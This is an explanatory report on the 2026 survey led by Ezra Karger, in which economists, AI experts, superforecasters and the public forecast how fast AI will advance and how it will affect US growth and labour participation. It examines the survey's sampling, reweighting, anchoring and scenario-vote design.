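# How economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public forecast AI's pace and economic effects: the 2026 survey led by Ezra Karger

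## What the survey asked and why

Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, a team of fifteen researchers asked several groups how artificial intelligence will affect the US economy. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people who were exceptionally accurate in past forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, led the project with Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict events. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the respondents' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 and their views on six government policies.

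The median respondent expects AI to advance a great deal by 2030 but expects US economic growth of about 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% of the last five years. Economists on average give a 14% chance that AI will advance very fast. If it does, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and a fall in the share of adults who work or look for work from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts disagree widely, and more about what very capable AI would do to an economy than about how soon it will exist.

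### Three questions inside one forecast

An economist who predicts that AI will add almost nothing to growth before 2030 may think the technology is about to stall. Or she may think that AI will soon be able to do most office work, but that hospitals, courts and insurers will take twenty years to allow it. Readers can't tell which she believes from her growth forecast alone.

Karger and colleagues argue that debates about AI and the economy tend to mix up three questions: how capable AI systems will become, what capable systems will do to growth, jobs and inequality, and what governments should do about it. They set out to address this confusion.

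Different people usually study AI's capabilities and its economic effects. Computer scientists build benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do), and a small field of researchers collects predictions about future capabilities. Economists study the effects, but standard theory gives them limited guidance. Automating some tasks often raises the value of the tasks left to people, so in textbook models rapid technological change can raise or lower employment in the short run and has no effect on it in the long run. The effects of powerful technologies can also take decades to appear in national statistics. Policy depends on both how fast AI advances and how it affects the economy. If AI spreads slowly and unevenly, help for particular displaced workers may be enough, whereas fast, broad automation might call for changes to the whole tax and benefit system.

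Earlier surveys covered AI's capabilities and its economic effects separately. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. The Clark Center, which regularly polls a panel of leading US economists, asked whether they agreed that AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over ten years, but did not ask for numerical forecasts. Neither survey shows whether people who expect little growth do so because they expect slow progress in AI or because they doubt that even rapid progress would do much for the economy.

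Karger's team therefore put all three questions to the same people. Respondents first divided 100% probability among three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. AI is a useful assistant in the slow scenario, is an effective collaborator across many fields in the moderate one, and surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. Respondents then forecast the economy under each scenario. Finally, they estimated how each of the six policies would affect growth and the labour force, and said whether they supported it.

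The team told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations might delay its use. Without this instruction, some people could easily have taken "rapid progress" to mean "rapid economic change", and the first two questions would have merged again.

Asking separate questions instead of a single blended one also let the team test a claim that the economist Tom Cunningham made in 2025. He argued that forecasters mostly share the same economic logic but disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive at all.

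### The range of public claims

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In an interview published in May 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which the economy grows at 10% a year while a fifth of people have no job. The investor Vinod Khosla went further and predicted that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030, according to Casselman's New York Times article *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

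A few months after Amodei's interview, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a very different estimate. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) estimated that AI would raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, compared with what it would have been without AI.

Arnon's estimate starts with the about 40% of US labour income that goes to work generative AI could potentially automate. Arnon assumes that automation will eventually pay off for 23% of that work, or a little under 10% of the economy. In the estimate, AI saves roughly 25% of labour costs on this work at first and up to 40% in later decades, and businesses adopt it at about the same pace as earlier digital technologies. Together, these figures imply a small boost to growth, peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Arnon warns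 that the data are limited, and the estimate leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of invention.

The two claims also measure different things, so they are hard to compare. Arnon's 1.5% is a total increase in the size of the economy, which then grows at nearly its old pace. That increase equals about seven months of ordinary growth at 2.5% a year. Amodei's 10% is an annual growth rate, and an economy that sustained it for a decade would be about 2.6 times its original size.

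Amodei and Arnon start from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Amodei has in mind AI that can do whole jobs and that firms adopt almost at once. Arnon begins with a list of tasks that existing tools could do, and allows for gradual improvement. Someone who thinks that list is about to get much longer could accept both Arnon's arithmetic and Amodei's conclusion.

The range has not narrowed since the survey closed. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, runs one model of the economy under three sets of assumptions. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports the same results in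 dollars. By January 2030 the US economy would be worth $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and say they are not predictions. Their model can therefore show what would have to be true for Amodei to be right, but not how likely anyone thinks that is. Karger's survey provides probabilities of that kind, though they measure only opinion.

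Claims differ even within Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, traced how Amodei moved from a severe warning in January 2026 to a milder account in May, in which workers whose jobs are 90% automated become far more productive at the remaining 10%. By Lichtenberg's account, Amodei returned in June to the view that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

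Current statistics are not enough to tell how much AI will eventually affect the economy. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board staff review *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged that the effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far. One would expect small effects at this stage whether AI never changes the economy much or is in the early years of changing it greatly.

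### What the forecasts measure

**Gross domestic product**, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Growth here means the yearly percentage change in GDP, adjusted for inflation. The team asked for five-year averages, which reduce the effect of one bad year. A "2030" forecast therefore covers 2025 to 2029, and a "2050" forecast covers 2045 to 2049.

**Total factor productivity**, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's workforce and its stock of machines and buildings each grow by 1% and output grows by 2%, TFP has grown by about 1%. TFP is useful for assessing AI's economic effects because a boom in data centre construction can raise GDP for a while without making anything more efficient. US TFP has recently grown by about 1% a year.

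**The labour force participation rate** is the share of civilians aged 16 and over, outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025, and one percentage point is about 2.7 million people. A laid-off accountant who keeps applying for jobs is unemployed but still in the labour force. If she stops looking, she leaves the labour force and the unemployment rate falls. Unemployment could in principle reach Amodei's figure of 20% with no change in participation.

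For growth and participation, respondents made percentile forecasts, giving a middle estimate and, in some cases, a low and a high one. The median economist's figures for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario were 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%. A person who gives those three numbers sees a 10% chance that growth falls below 1.2%, a 50% chance that it exceeds 3.3%, and a 10% chance that it exceeds 5.5%.

The distinction that matters most for reading the results is between unconditional and conditional forecasts. An **unconditional forecast** is what a respondent expects, all things considered, with every view about AI already folded in. A **conditional forecast** is what the same respondent expects if one named scenario comes true. Here are two invented forecasters, each asked about annual GDP growth:

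| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A: chance of scenario | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| Forecaster A: growth in that scenario | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Forecaster B: chance of scenario | 60% | 35% | 5% | |
| Forecaster B: growth in that scenario | 2.1% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 2.5% |

The last column is the average of the growth figures, weighted by the probability of each scenario. For A that is 0.2 × 2.1 + 0.4 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 2.8, or 2.5. B's average is also 2.5, but A thinks powerful AI is fairly likely and would have little effect on the economy, while B thinks it is unlikely but would transform the economy. If rapid progress did arrive, A would raise her growth forecast only slightly, while B would more than double his.

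The weighted sum is exact only for averages. Karger's team asked for medians, so a respondent's all-things-considered answer can differ slightly from the weighted figure without being inconsistent.

### Authors, funding and versions

Karger, who is joint first author with Kuusela, works at the Chicago Fed, which issued the paper in its working paper series. None of the other fourteen authors works there. Seven, including Kuusela, belong to the Forecasting Research Institute. The others come from Yale, Toronto, Virginia, Mississippi State, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania author is Philip Tetlock, whose research on forecasting tournaments gave rise to the word "superforecaster". People sometimes mistake the study for the Federal Reserve's own. For example, *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a June 2026 commentary in the newsletter Klement on Investing, described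 the team as researchers around Karger "from the Federal Reserve".

The paper carries the standard notice that its views are not necessarily those of the Chicago Fed or the Federal Reserve System. The surveyed economists forecast growth about half a percentage point higher than the Fed's policymaking committee and seven other official and private forecasters, whose figures for 2025 to 2029 fall between 1.9% and 2.1%.

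Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the survey. It has also funded much research on the dangers of advanced AI. The headline growth forecast was modest, though a reader might reasonably wonder whether such a funder would prefer dramatic numbers.

The working paper is dated March 2026. At the end of that month, the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary for general readers under the same title, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. According to the summary, the survey's longer-term purpose is to record precise forecasts so that people can check in 2030 which group came closest. In April, Karger and colleagues reissued the paper as Working Paper 35046 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main outlet for unpublished work by US economists.

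Press coverage started within days. Casselman distinguished the two kinds of forecast, reporting that most economists expected growth close to historical patterns and a far more drastic outcome only if AI improved rapidly. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026), a short item for the news site Semafor, opened with substantial gains and significant job losses and mentioned the "fastest scenarios" only afterwards. Klement's June commentary instead concluded that the impact would be moderate at best. All three writers could support their accounts with figures from the paper.

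*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is dated March 2026, but the Chicago Fed's web page for it gives May 2026. The abstract and its figures are the same in both, and the page mentions no revision. EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, lists the paper under Abaluck, Bryan and colleagues (2026), with the authors in alphabetical order. Its record, last updated on 26 November 2026, still had only the 225-page March version.

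## Who answered and how their answers were processed

Karger's team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. The team then removed those who turned out not to fit the groups, leaving 121. The forecasts that the press attributed to "economists" come from 69 of these 121 people. The team weighted the 69 people's forecasts unequally, which changed some of the headline numbers substantially.

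### How the team found people

Economists in the survey had to hold a PhD in economics or a related field and work as economists for an organisation in a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They also needed at least 300 citations or a post at one of the world's 100 top-ranked economics institutions.

To find economists who work on AI, the team searched RePEc, a large catalogue of economics research, and ranked people who had written papers on AI by citations, adjusted for each paper's age. It added speakers from conferences on AI and the economy, and staff of the top 100 institutions who had written about AI's economic effects. To find economists who study growth and technology more generally, it invited the 500 highest-ranked authors and 1,000 randomly chosen people from the same institutions. It also tried to reach "well-known" economists: every Nobel laureate in economics,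 all current and former members of the Clark Center panel, and the 200 highest-ranked authors at US institutions.

The AI industry professionals came from two lists, one of research and engineering staff at the companies behind the largest or best-rated language models, and one of technical staff at up to 30 private AI companies that had each raised at least $500 million. About four-fifths of the industry invitations went to people on the second list. The team accepted people who build tools on top of leading models as well as those who train them, so an "AI industry professional" in the survey doesn't necessarily work at a frontier lab.

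The team took the names of AI policy professionals from the staff pages of 53 US think tanks, or AI programmes within them. It reached superforecasters through contacts from earlier projects. Most had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, and the rest had excelled on the website Good Judgment Open. Both contests dealt with geopolitical events, so a good record in them is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting the economy of 2050. The team recruited members of the public through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel of paid survey takers.

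### Response rates and pay

| Group | Invited | Finished | Kept | Share of invited who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | at least 2,063 | 90 | 69 | at most 4.4% |
| AI industry professionals | up to 2,209 | 30 | 27 | at least 1.4% |
| AI policy professionals | up to 594 | 27 | 25 | at least 4.5% |
| All experts | 4,866 | 147 | 121 | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 38 | 70% |
| General public | 1,395 | 401 | 401 | 29% |

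The first three rows give limits because Karger and colleagues report invitations separately for each list, and some people were on more than one. The team aimed for 50 people in each expert group, including 50 of each type of economist, and missed every target.

The 3% response rate is unsurprising given that the survey took eight hours on average. The team paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, so a typical expert earned about $800. Superforecasters got $60 an hour and still took part at a far higher rate, probably because they already knew the researchers. Members of the public received a flat $30, later raised to $40. Anyone who spent eight hours on the survey for that fee earned at most $5 an hour, though many presumably worked faster. The team also offered experts ten $500 prizes for the best written explanations, superforecasters two $500 prizes and the public twenty $100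 prizes.

The low response rate matters if the people who took part think differently from those who declined. For example, an economist who considers AI a passing fad may not want to spend a working day forecasting its effects, and an engineer who expects it to transform everything within three years may be too busy to take part. These refusals would skew the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which kind was more common.

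Of the 26 experts the team removed, 21 had answered as economists. They made up nearly one in four of the economists who finished the survey. Before sending invitations, the team had used an AI system with web search to check whether some of the candidates met the criteria, but that version used an older model and wrongly approved some people. After the survey closed, the team ran a better version and used its results, along with information collected by human assistants, to decide which experts to keep.

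### The economists who took part

The 69 economists who answered were younger, less senior and more likely to work in Europe than the people the team had invited. Sixty per cent worked in Europe (compared with 41% of those invited) and 35% in North America (55%). Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience (57%), 37% had published in one of the five most prestigious economics journals (56%), and 10% had at least 10,000 citations (26%).

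Most of the people forecasting the US economy worked outside the United States. They may know less about things like why Americans leave the labour force, though their forecasts aren't necessarily worse.

Only two of the 69 economists who responded came from the list of well-known economists. Another 43 study growth and technology, and 24 work on AI. The general summary by Karger and colleagues describes the respondents as "leading economists" and mentions Nobel laureates among the people sampled, which is a fair description of who was invited. The respondents are established researchers, as the entry criteria required, but the survey provides very little evidence of what the most famous economists think.

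### Checking answers for contradictions

After collecting the answers, the team ran seven checks on each expert's and superforecaster's forecasts. When a check flagged an answer, the team emailed the person to explain the problem and invite a revision. It told people they could keep any answers they had intended, and offered $50 to those who spent substantial time on the review.

The team discarded forecasts only when a person's overall forecast contradicted their forecasts for the three scenarios and the person did not fix the contradiction. It then dropped all of that person's forecasts of that quantity for that year. For example, someone might forecast median growth of 2.1% in the slow scenario, 2.4% in the moderate and 2.8% in the rapid, but 2.0% overall. The three scenarios are meant to cover every possibility, so if growth has at least an even chance of reaching 2.1% in each of them,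 it has at least an even chance of reaching 2.1% overall, and a median of 2.0% makes no sense.

The other checks flagged answers that were odd but could be sincere. One flagged people whose forecasts did not rise or fall steadily from the slow scenario to the rapid one. Another flagged annual growth forecasts below −2% or above 30%, and participation rates outside 25–85%. A third tested whether the all-things-considered forecast roughly matched the weighted sum of the scenario forecasts, but the printed rule is extremely loose. If someone's all-things-considered forecast is 2.5% growth, the rule flags it only when the weighted sum is above 15% or below −10%. The formula may contain an error, since the Chicago Fed does not edit its working papers.

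A more questionable check flagged anyone who thought AI progress would push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of respondents. Anyone emailed about this learns that their view is unusual, and may move towards the majority for that reason alone. The team wanted to catch typing errors, and some of the flagged answers surely were errors, but the check also risks removing some real disagreement.

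Checking and filtering had a small overall effect. In the rapid scenario, they lowered economists' median growth forecast for 2030 from 3.5% to 3.3%, superforecasters' median growth forecast for 2050 from 4.5% to 4.0%, and AI experts' forecast of the participation rate in 2050 from 55% to 54%.

The team did not invite members of the public to revise, and it discarded far more of their answers. It dropped 106 of the public's 401 forecasts of growth to 2030 and three of the economists' 69. For total factor productivity, the main chart uses answers from 210 members of the public, about half the group. The public's results on technical questions therefore come only from people who answered consistently, who may not be typical even of this online panel.

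Filtering also explains why the same forecast sometimes appears with two values. The line charts include only people who gave valid answers for both 2030 and 2050, while the appendix tables treat each year separately. For example, economists' median forecast for the labor force participation rate in 2030 under the rapid scenario is 59.3% in the tables and the paper's text but 59.1% in the chart. Where the chart and text differ, this report uses the figure in the text.

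### Reweighting the economists

The team gave some economists' answers more weight to correct for differences between those who responded and those invited. It used **raking**, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking adjusts the weights until the respondents' mix of experience matches that of the invited economists, then adjusts them again to match the mix of continents. The second step disturbs the first, so the process repeats until both mixes match those of the invited group.

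The economists' weights are quite uneven. About 18 economists have more than 20 years of experience, and after reweighting they account for 57% of the group. The most heavily weighted economist counts almost 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted and makes up about 6% of the total weight. If that person changed their mind about a policy, reported support among economists would move by about six percentage points.

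| Economists' median forecast | Unweighted | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth in the late 2040s, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in the late 2040s, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation rate in 2030, unconditional | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| Participation rate in 2030, rapid scenario | 60.0% | 59.3% |
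| Participation rate in 2050, unconditional | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Participation rate in 2050, rapid scenario | 58.0% | 55.0% |

Reweighting did not change the unconditional growth forecasts, but under the rapid scenario it lowered the forecasts for growth and for the number of people in the labour force. This suggests that the more senior and North American economists are gloomier about very capable AI than their younger European colleagues.

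One of the survey's best-known results is the forecast that the participation rate will fall to 55% by 2050, more than seven points below its 2025 level. Counting each economist equally gives a median forecast of 58%, a drop of less than five points. Karger and colleagues describe the longer-term differences in participation as moderate to large, but note that they lie well inside the range between respondents' low and high forecasts. That range is very wide because it reflects how unsure a typical economist is about 2050, and a three-point shift in the median can matter despite that uncertainty.

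There are good reasons to prefer the weighted figures, since they aim to represent everyone invited rather than only those who replied. But weighting corrects only for the traits it uses, and the team left out age, citations and top publications because 69 people are too few to balance on everything. Weighting also can't correct for attitudes. If senior American economists who worry about AI were more willing to answer than those who don't, giving the worried ones extra weight would make the bias larger.

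The team did not reweight any other group. Its results for AI experts, superforecasters and the public describe the people who took part, and the team warns against reading them as estimates for those populations as a whole.

### From individual answers to a group forecast

For each quantity, the team took the median of everyone's middle estimates. Where it had also asked for low and high estimates, it took the median of each separately. The economists' figures for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario (1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%) are therefore three separate medians, and perhaps no single economist gave all three.

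One extreme answer can't distort a median, but medians also hide extreme views. If three people give high estimates of 4%, 5.5% and 12%, the median is 5.5%, and it would still be 5.5% if the last person had said 40%. The range from the median low estimate to the median high estimate reflects how unsure a typical respondent is, but not how much respondents disagree.

To show disagreement too, the team fitted a probability curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. For its breakdown of disagreement, it also dropped people whose curves were inconsistent with one another. The averaged curves give wider ranges than the separate medians do. For growth in the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the economists' median high estimate is 7.0%, while the averaged curve gives a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. The team uses the separate medians for its main results, partly because earlier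 research suggests they may be more accurate.

The scenario probabilities work differently. The 14% chance that economists give to rapid progress is an average, and the median economist said 10%.

### Numbers on the survey screen

The survey showed respondents two sets of numbers that could have caused **anchoring**, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen.

The page for forecasting growth showed respondents a chart of past US growth, and other questions came with similar charts. The median growth forecast was almost the same as the recent rate on the chart. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on these charts, which could help explain why their forecasts are so much lower than those of some people in the AI industry.

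Anchoring is hard to distinguish from good judgement here. Experienced forecasters deliberately start from the historical rate, and the superforecasters cited past trends as the main reason for their growth forecasts. US growth has also been fairly stable for decades, so someone who had never seen the chart might still say 2.5%. The charts are more worrying in the rapid scenario, where the past is a poorer guide and respondents had little else to base their forecasts on. Hiding the charts from a random half of respondents would have directly tested whether the charts influenced the forecasts.

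The question about AI progress included another possible anchor. It showed respondents the average answers of 361 experts on an earlier panel, which were 29.8% for the slow scenario, 47.9% for the moderate and 22.3% for the rapid. Economists in the new survey then gave the moderate scenario 47.4% on average, half a point below the figure they had been shown.

The earlier panel had answered a different question, however. In June 2025 its members estimated what share of a future expert panel would choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. Karger's team asked for the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. If 48% of a panel votes for moderate progress and 22% for rapid, moderate wins easily. A respondent who fully trusted the earlier forecast should therefore have put the chance of the moderate scenario close to 100%, rather than copying the 48%, which was a vote share.

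On average, every group gave the rapid scenario a probability below the displayed 22.3%, from 12.6% among superforecasters to 18.1% among the public. If seeing that figure affected their answers, it most likely raised them, so it probably did not make people too sceptical of rapid AI progress.

### What groups this small can show

Even with a perfect invitation list, a different 69 economists would have produced somewhat different medians. To estimate how different, the team used a **bootstrap**: it drew random samples from its own respondents 3,000 times, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the median each time. The middle 95% of these results form a confidence interval. For the rapid scenario, the intervals look like this:

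| Group | Growth in the late 2040s | Participation rate in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% (3.0 to 4.0) | 55.0% (50.0 to 59.0) |
| AI experts | 5.3% (3.5 to 7.0) | 54.0% (50.0 to 59.0) |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% (2.8 to 5.0) | 54.6% (49.9 to 59.5) |
| General public | 4.5% (4.1 to 5.0) | 58.0% (57.0 to 60.0) |

The three smaller groups can't be ranked on participation because their intervals are nearly identical. On growth, AI experts look more optimistic than economists, but their intervals overlap between 3.5% and 4.0%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The difference between economists and the public is better supported because their intervals do not overlap.

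Unconditional forecasts for the near term are much more precise. For growth to 2030, the economists' interval runs from 2.0% to 2.8% and the superforecasters' from 2.4% to 2.6%. Even with small samples, these intervals are narrow enough to show that neither group expects a boom by 2030.

The samples are less useful for comparing smaller subgroups. Among the 25 policy professionals, for example, each person's answer accounts for four percentage points. The team usually combines them with the 27 industry professionals into one group of AI experts, which improves precision but merges people with different jobs and perhaps different incentives.

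The intervals also account only for random sampling error, not for any bias from the 97% of experts who did not finish. A second sample offers a partial check on that bias. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. The panel's 54 economists gave a median of 4.0% for growth in the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, and 55.0% for participation in 2050. Their growth figure matches the main survey's unweighted result and their participation figure matches the weighted one, so the comparison does not settle which is better. It does suggest that the main forecasts did not depend just on who happened to reply, although people who agree to monthly surveys about AI may be unusual in much the same way as those who finished the main survey.

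## How fast each group expects AI to advance

On average, every group gave more than half of its probability to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined but considered the rapid scenario the least likely of the three. Economists and AI experts gave nearly identical odds. But when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question with another panel in February 2026, the median economist thought rapid progress twice as likely.

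### What AI can do in each scenario

Each scenario consists of a few paragraphs of concrete examples. In shortened form:

| By the end of 2030, AI can... | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Review literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solve hard problems in new ways | Run labs with human assistants and make rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion parts | Do years of research in days, weeks or months, and create bespoke cancer cures |
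| **Software** | Do about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Do almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Match or beat every human freelancer |
| **Creative work** | Write decent short stories | Write novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Write novels of Pulitzer Prize standard |
| **Agency** | Do well-defined assistant tasks of up to an hour | Manage projects lasting several days, including suppliers and budgets | Run a publishing company as well as a highly competent CEO |
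| **Robotics** | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home at human speed, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can | Do housework and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

The software examples are the easiest to compare with real systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that in August 2025, shortly before the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a professional about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeding more than half the time. Even the slow scenario was a clear improvement on that, since its eight-hour jobs are three and a half times as long. The five-day jobs in the moderate scenario are about 17 times as long.

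Karger and colleagues count a capability as achieved only if some AI system can do the task cheaply and reliably. "Reliably" usually means at least as dependably as people who do the task for a living. "Cheaply" means that the computing costs no more than the salary of a 2025 professional who spends the same amount of time on the task. Read literally, this oddly sets a lower cost limit for faster AI, since a system that finishes a day's work in six minutes may cost only six minutes of a professional's pay. Most respondents probably took the rule to mean that the AI must be no more expensive than hiring someone. The limit covers only computing costs, so a household robot could qualify even if the machine itself were very expensive.

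A capability counts whether or not anyone uses it, so an AI that could do all of a paralegal's work would count even if no law firm let it work with clients.

### A forecast of a vote

Each probability in the survey is the chance that a scenario will win a vote. AI researchers, economists and policy specialists will vote for the scenario that best matches the world at the end of 2030.

This indirect wording makes the forecasts checkable, because the team can convene a panel in 2030 and count votes, whereas nobody can measure whether progress was "rapid". Karger has also defended this kind of question with the example of Bob, who is so stubborn that he will call any future rapid. Bob's own verdict in 2030 would be useless, but he can still make a good forecast of what his peers will say.

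Similar wording had already caused confusion in summer 2025, when the first survey of the institute's monthly expert panel, LEAP, asked panellists to predict shares of the vote. *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the results, presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected this after critics objected.

One critic, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives an example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that also applies to the question Karger's team used. Because a panel can make mistakes, the chance that it will declare an unlikely outcome tends to be higher than the chance of the outcome itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She is 90% sure that the panel would recognize rapid progress, and she sees a 20% chance that it would mistake slower progress for rapid.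 She should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If she instead thinks the panel has a 10% chance of getting it wrong either way, the answer is about 28%.

Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. titotal suspects that many people answering the 2025 question reported how likely they thought each kind of progress was, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. If people did the same in the 2026 survey, their answers are closer to what most readers take them to mean.

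A scenario can also win the vote without coming true in full, because panellists only choose the best match. If by 2030 AI could beat every freelance programmer and do years of research in weeks, but robots still couldn't fix a leaking pipe, some panellists would choose the rapid scenario and others the moderate one. The instructions noted that progress might be uneven and called for an overall judgement. The economists' 14% is therefore not the chance that everything in the rapid scenario will happen.

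None of the scenarios describes a future in which AI barely improves, so anyone who expected a stall had to choose "slow". Yarrow Bouchard, the forum writer who first noticed the 2025 error, argued in a comment on titotal's post that even the slow scenario was wildly optimistic, and put its chance of coming true well below 1 in 1,000. For example, forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard worried that labelling this much progress "slow" would raise people's expectations. That worry is reasonable, but Bouchard's forecast was much too pessimistic about software and research, where AI had already passed the slow scenario by late 2026.

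### How the groups answered

The table gives each group's average probability, with the range that holds the middle half of its answers in brackets.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% (17–60) | 47.4% (32–65) | 14.0% (7–20) |
| AI experts | 38.1% (17–60) | 45.9% (30–60) | 16.1% (5–20) |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% (30–66) | 42.4% (30–55) | 12.6% (5–15) |
| General public | 40.8% (20–60) | 41.0% (30–55) | 18.1% (5–25) |

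In their general summary, Karger and colleagues add together the probabilities of moderate and rapid progress, which total 61% for economists, 62% for AI experts, 55% for superforecasters and 59% for the public. They describe this as an expectation of significant progress, which is fair, though economists still gave slow progress a nearly 40% chance.

The AI experts agree surprisingly closely with the economists, given what some heads of AI companies predict. But the expert group mixes policy researchers with several kinds of industry staff, so the survey can't show whether people who train the most advanced models would give similar odds.

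Superforecasters were the most sceptical. On average they considered slow progress slightly more likely than moderate progress, although their median answers put moderate ahead, 46% to 41%. Their record in geopolitical tournaments lends weight to that scepticism, but their forecasts about AI have been less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most.

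Forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups, so a person's profession is a very weak predictor of how fast they expect AI to advance. The average chance each group gave to slow progress ranged only from 38% to 45%, but a quarter of AI experts put it at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. For the rapid scenario, the group averages were less than six points apart, while the middle half of superforecasters' forecasts spanned ten points, the narrowest spread of any group.

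Three-quarters of economists and three-quarters of AI experts gave the rapid-progress scenario a probability of 20% or less.

### The February 2026 repeat

The LEAP repeat ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026, just as the main survey was closing. The panel's 231 experts included 54 economists, 126 AI industry and policy professionals and 51 computer scientists, a group that the main survey did not have. Another 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public also took part. In this table of median probabilities, the main survey's figure comes first and LEAP's second:

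| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% / 25% | 50% / 50% | 10% / 20% |
| AI experts | 30% / 20% | 50% / 55% | 15% / 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% / 26% | 46% / 54% | 10% / 15% |
| General public | 30% / 28% | 45% / 49% | 19% / 20% |
| Computer scientists | – / 25% | – / 51% | – / 15% |

Every group except the public gave slow progress much lower odds in LEAP. The doubling among economists may overstate the difference, because people tend to give round numbers and a median can jump from 10% to 20% when only some of them think differently. The gap is still large enough to need explaining. Karger and colleagues suggest that the timing of the surveys and the kinds of people who answered them may explain it.

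Timing is a plausible explanation because AI improved quickly while the main survey was open. In early April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding agents had progressed faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. They moved their forecasts for fully automated coding more than a year earlier. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who answered Karger's survey in October 2025 would have done so before most of this progress.

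LEAP also provides evidence that people changed their minds. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. This resembles the gap between the two surveys, where the public's answers also barely differ. However, the question was about AI's effects rather than its abilities, and most people's answers moved by no more than one point in either direction.

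The two surveys also drew on different kinds of people. LEAP recruited its economists for their work on AI, while only 24 of the 69 economists in the main survey specialise in it. Among LEAP's original industry members, 26% worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. People who have built careers around AI may well expect more of it. Karger and colleagues also note that economists make up 57% of the experts in the main survey but only 23% of those in LEAP. That affects the combined figures for all experts, but it can't explain why the two groups of economists gave different forecasts.

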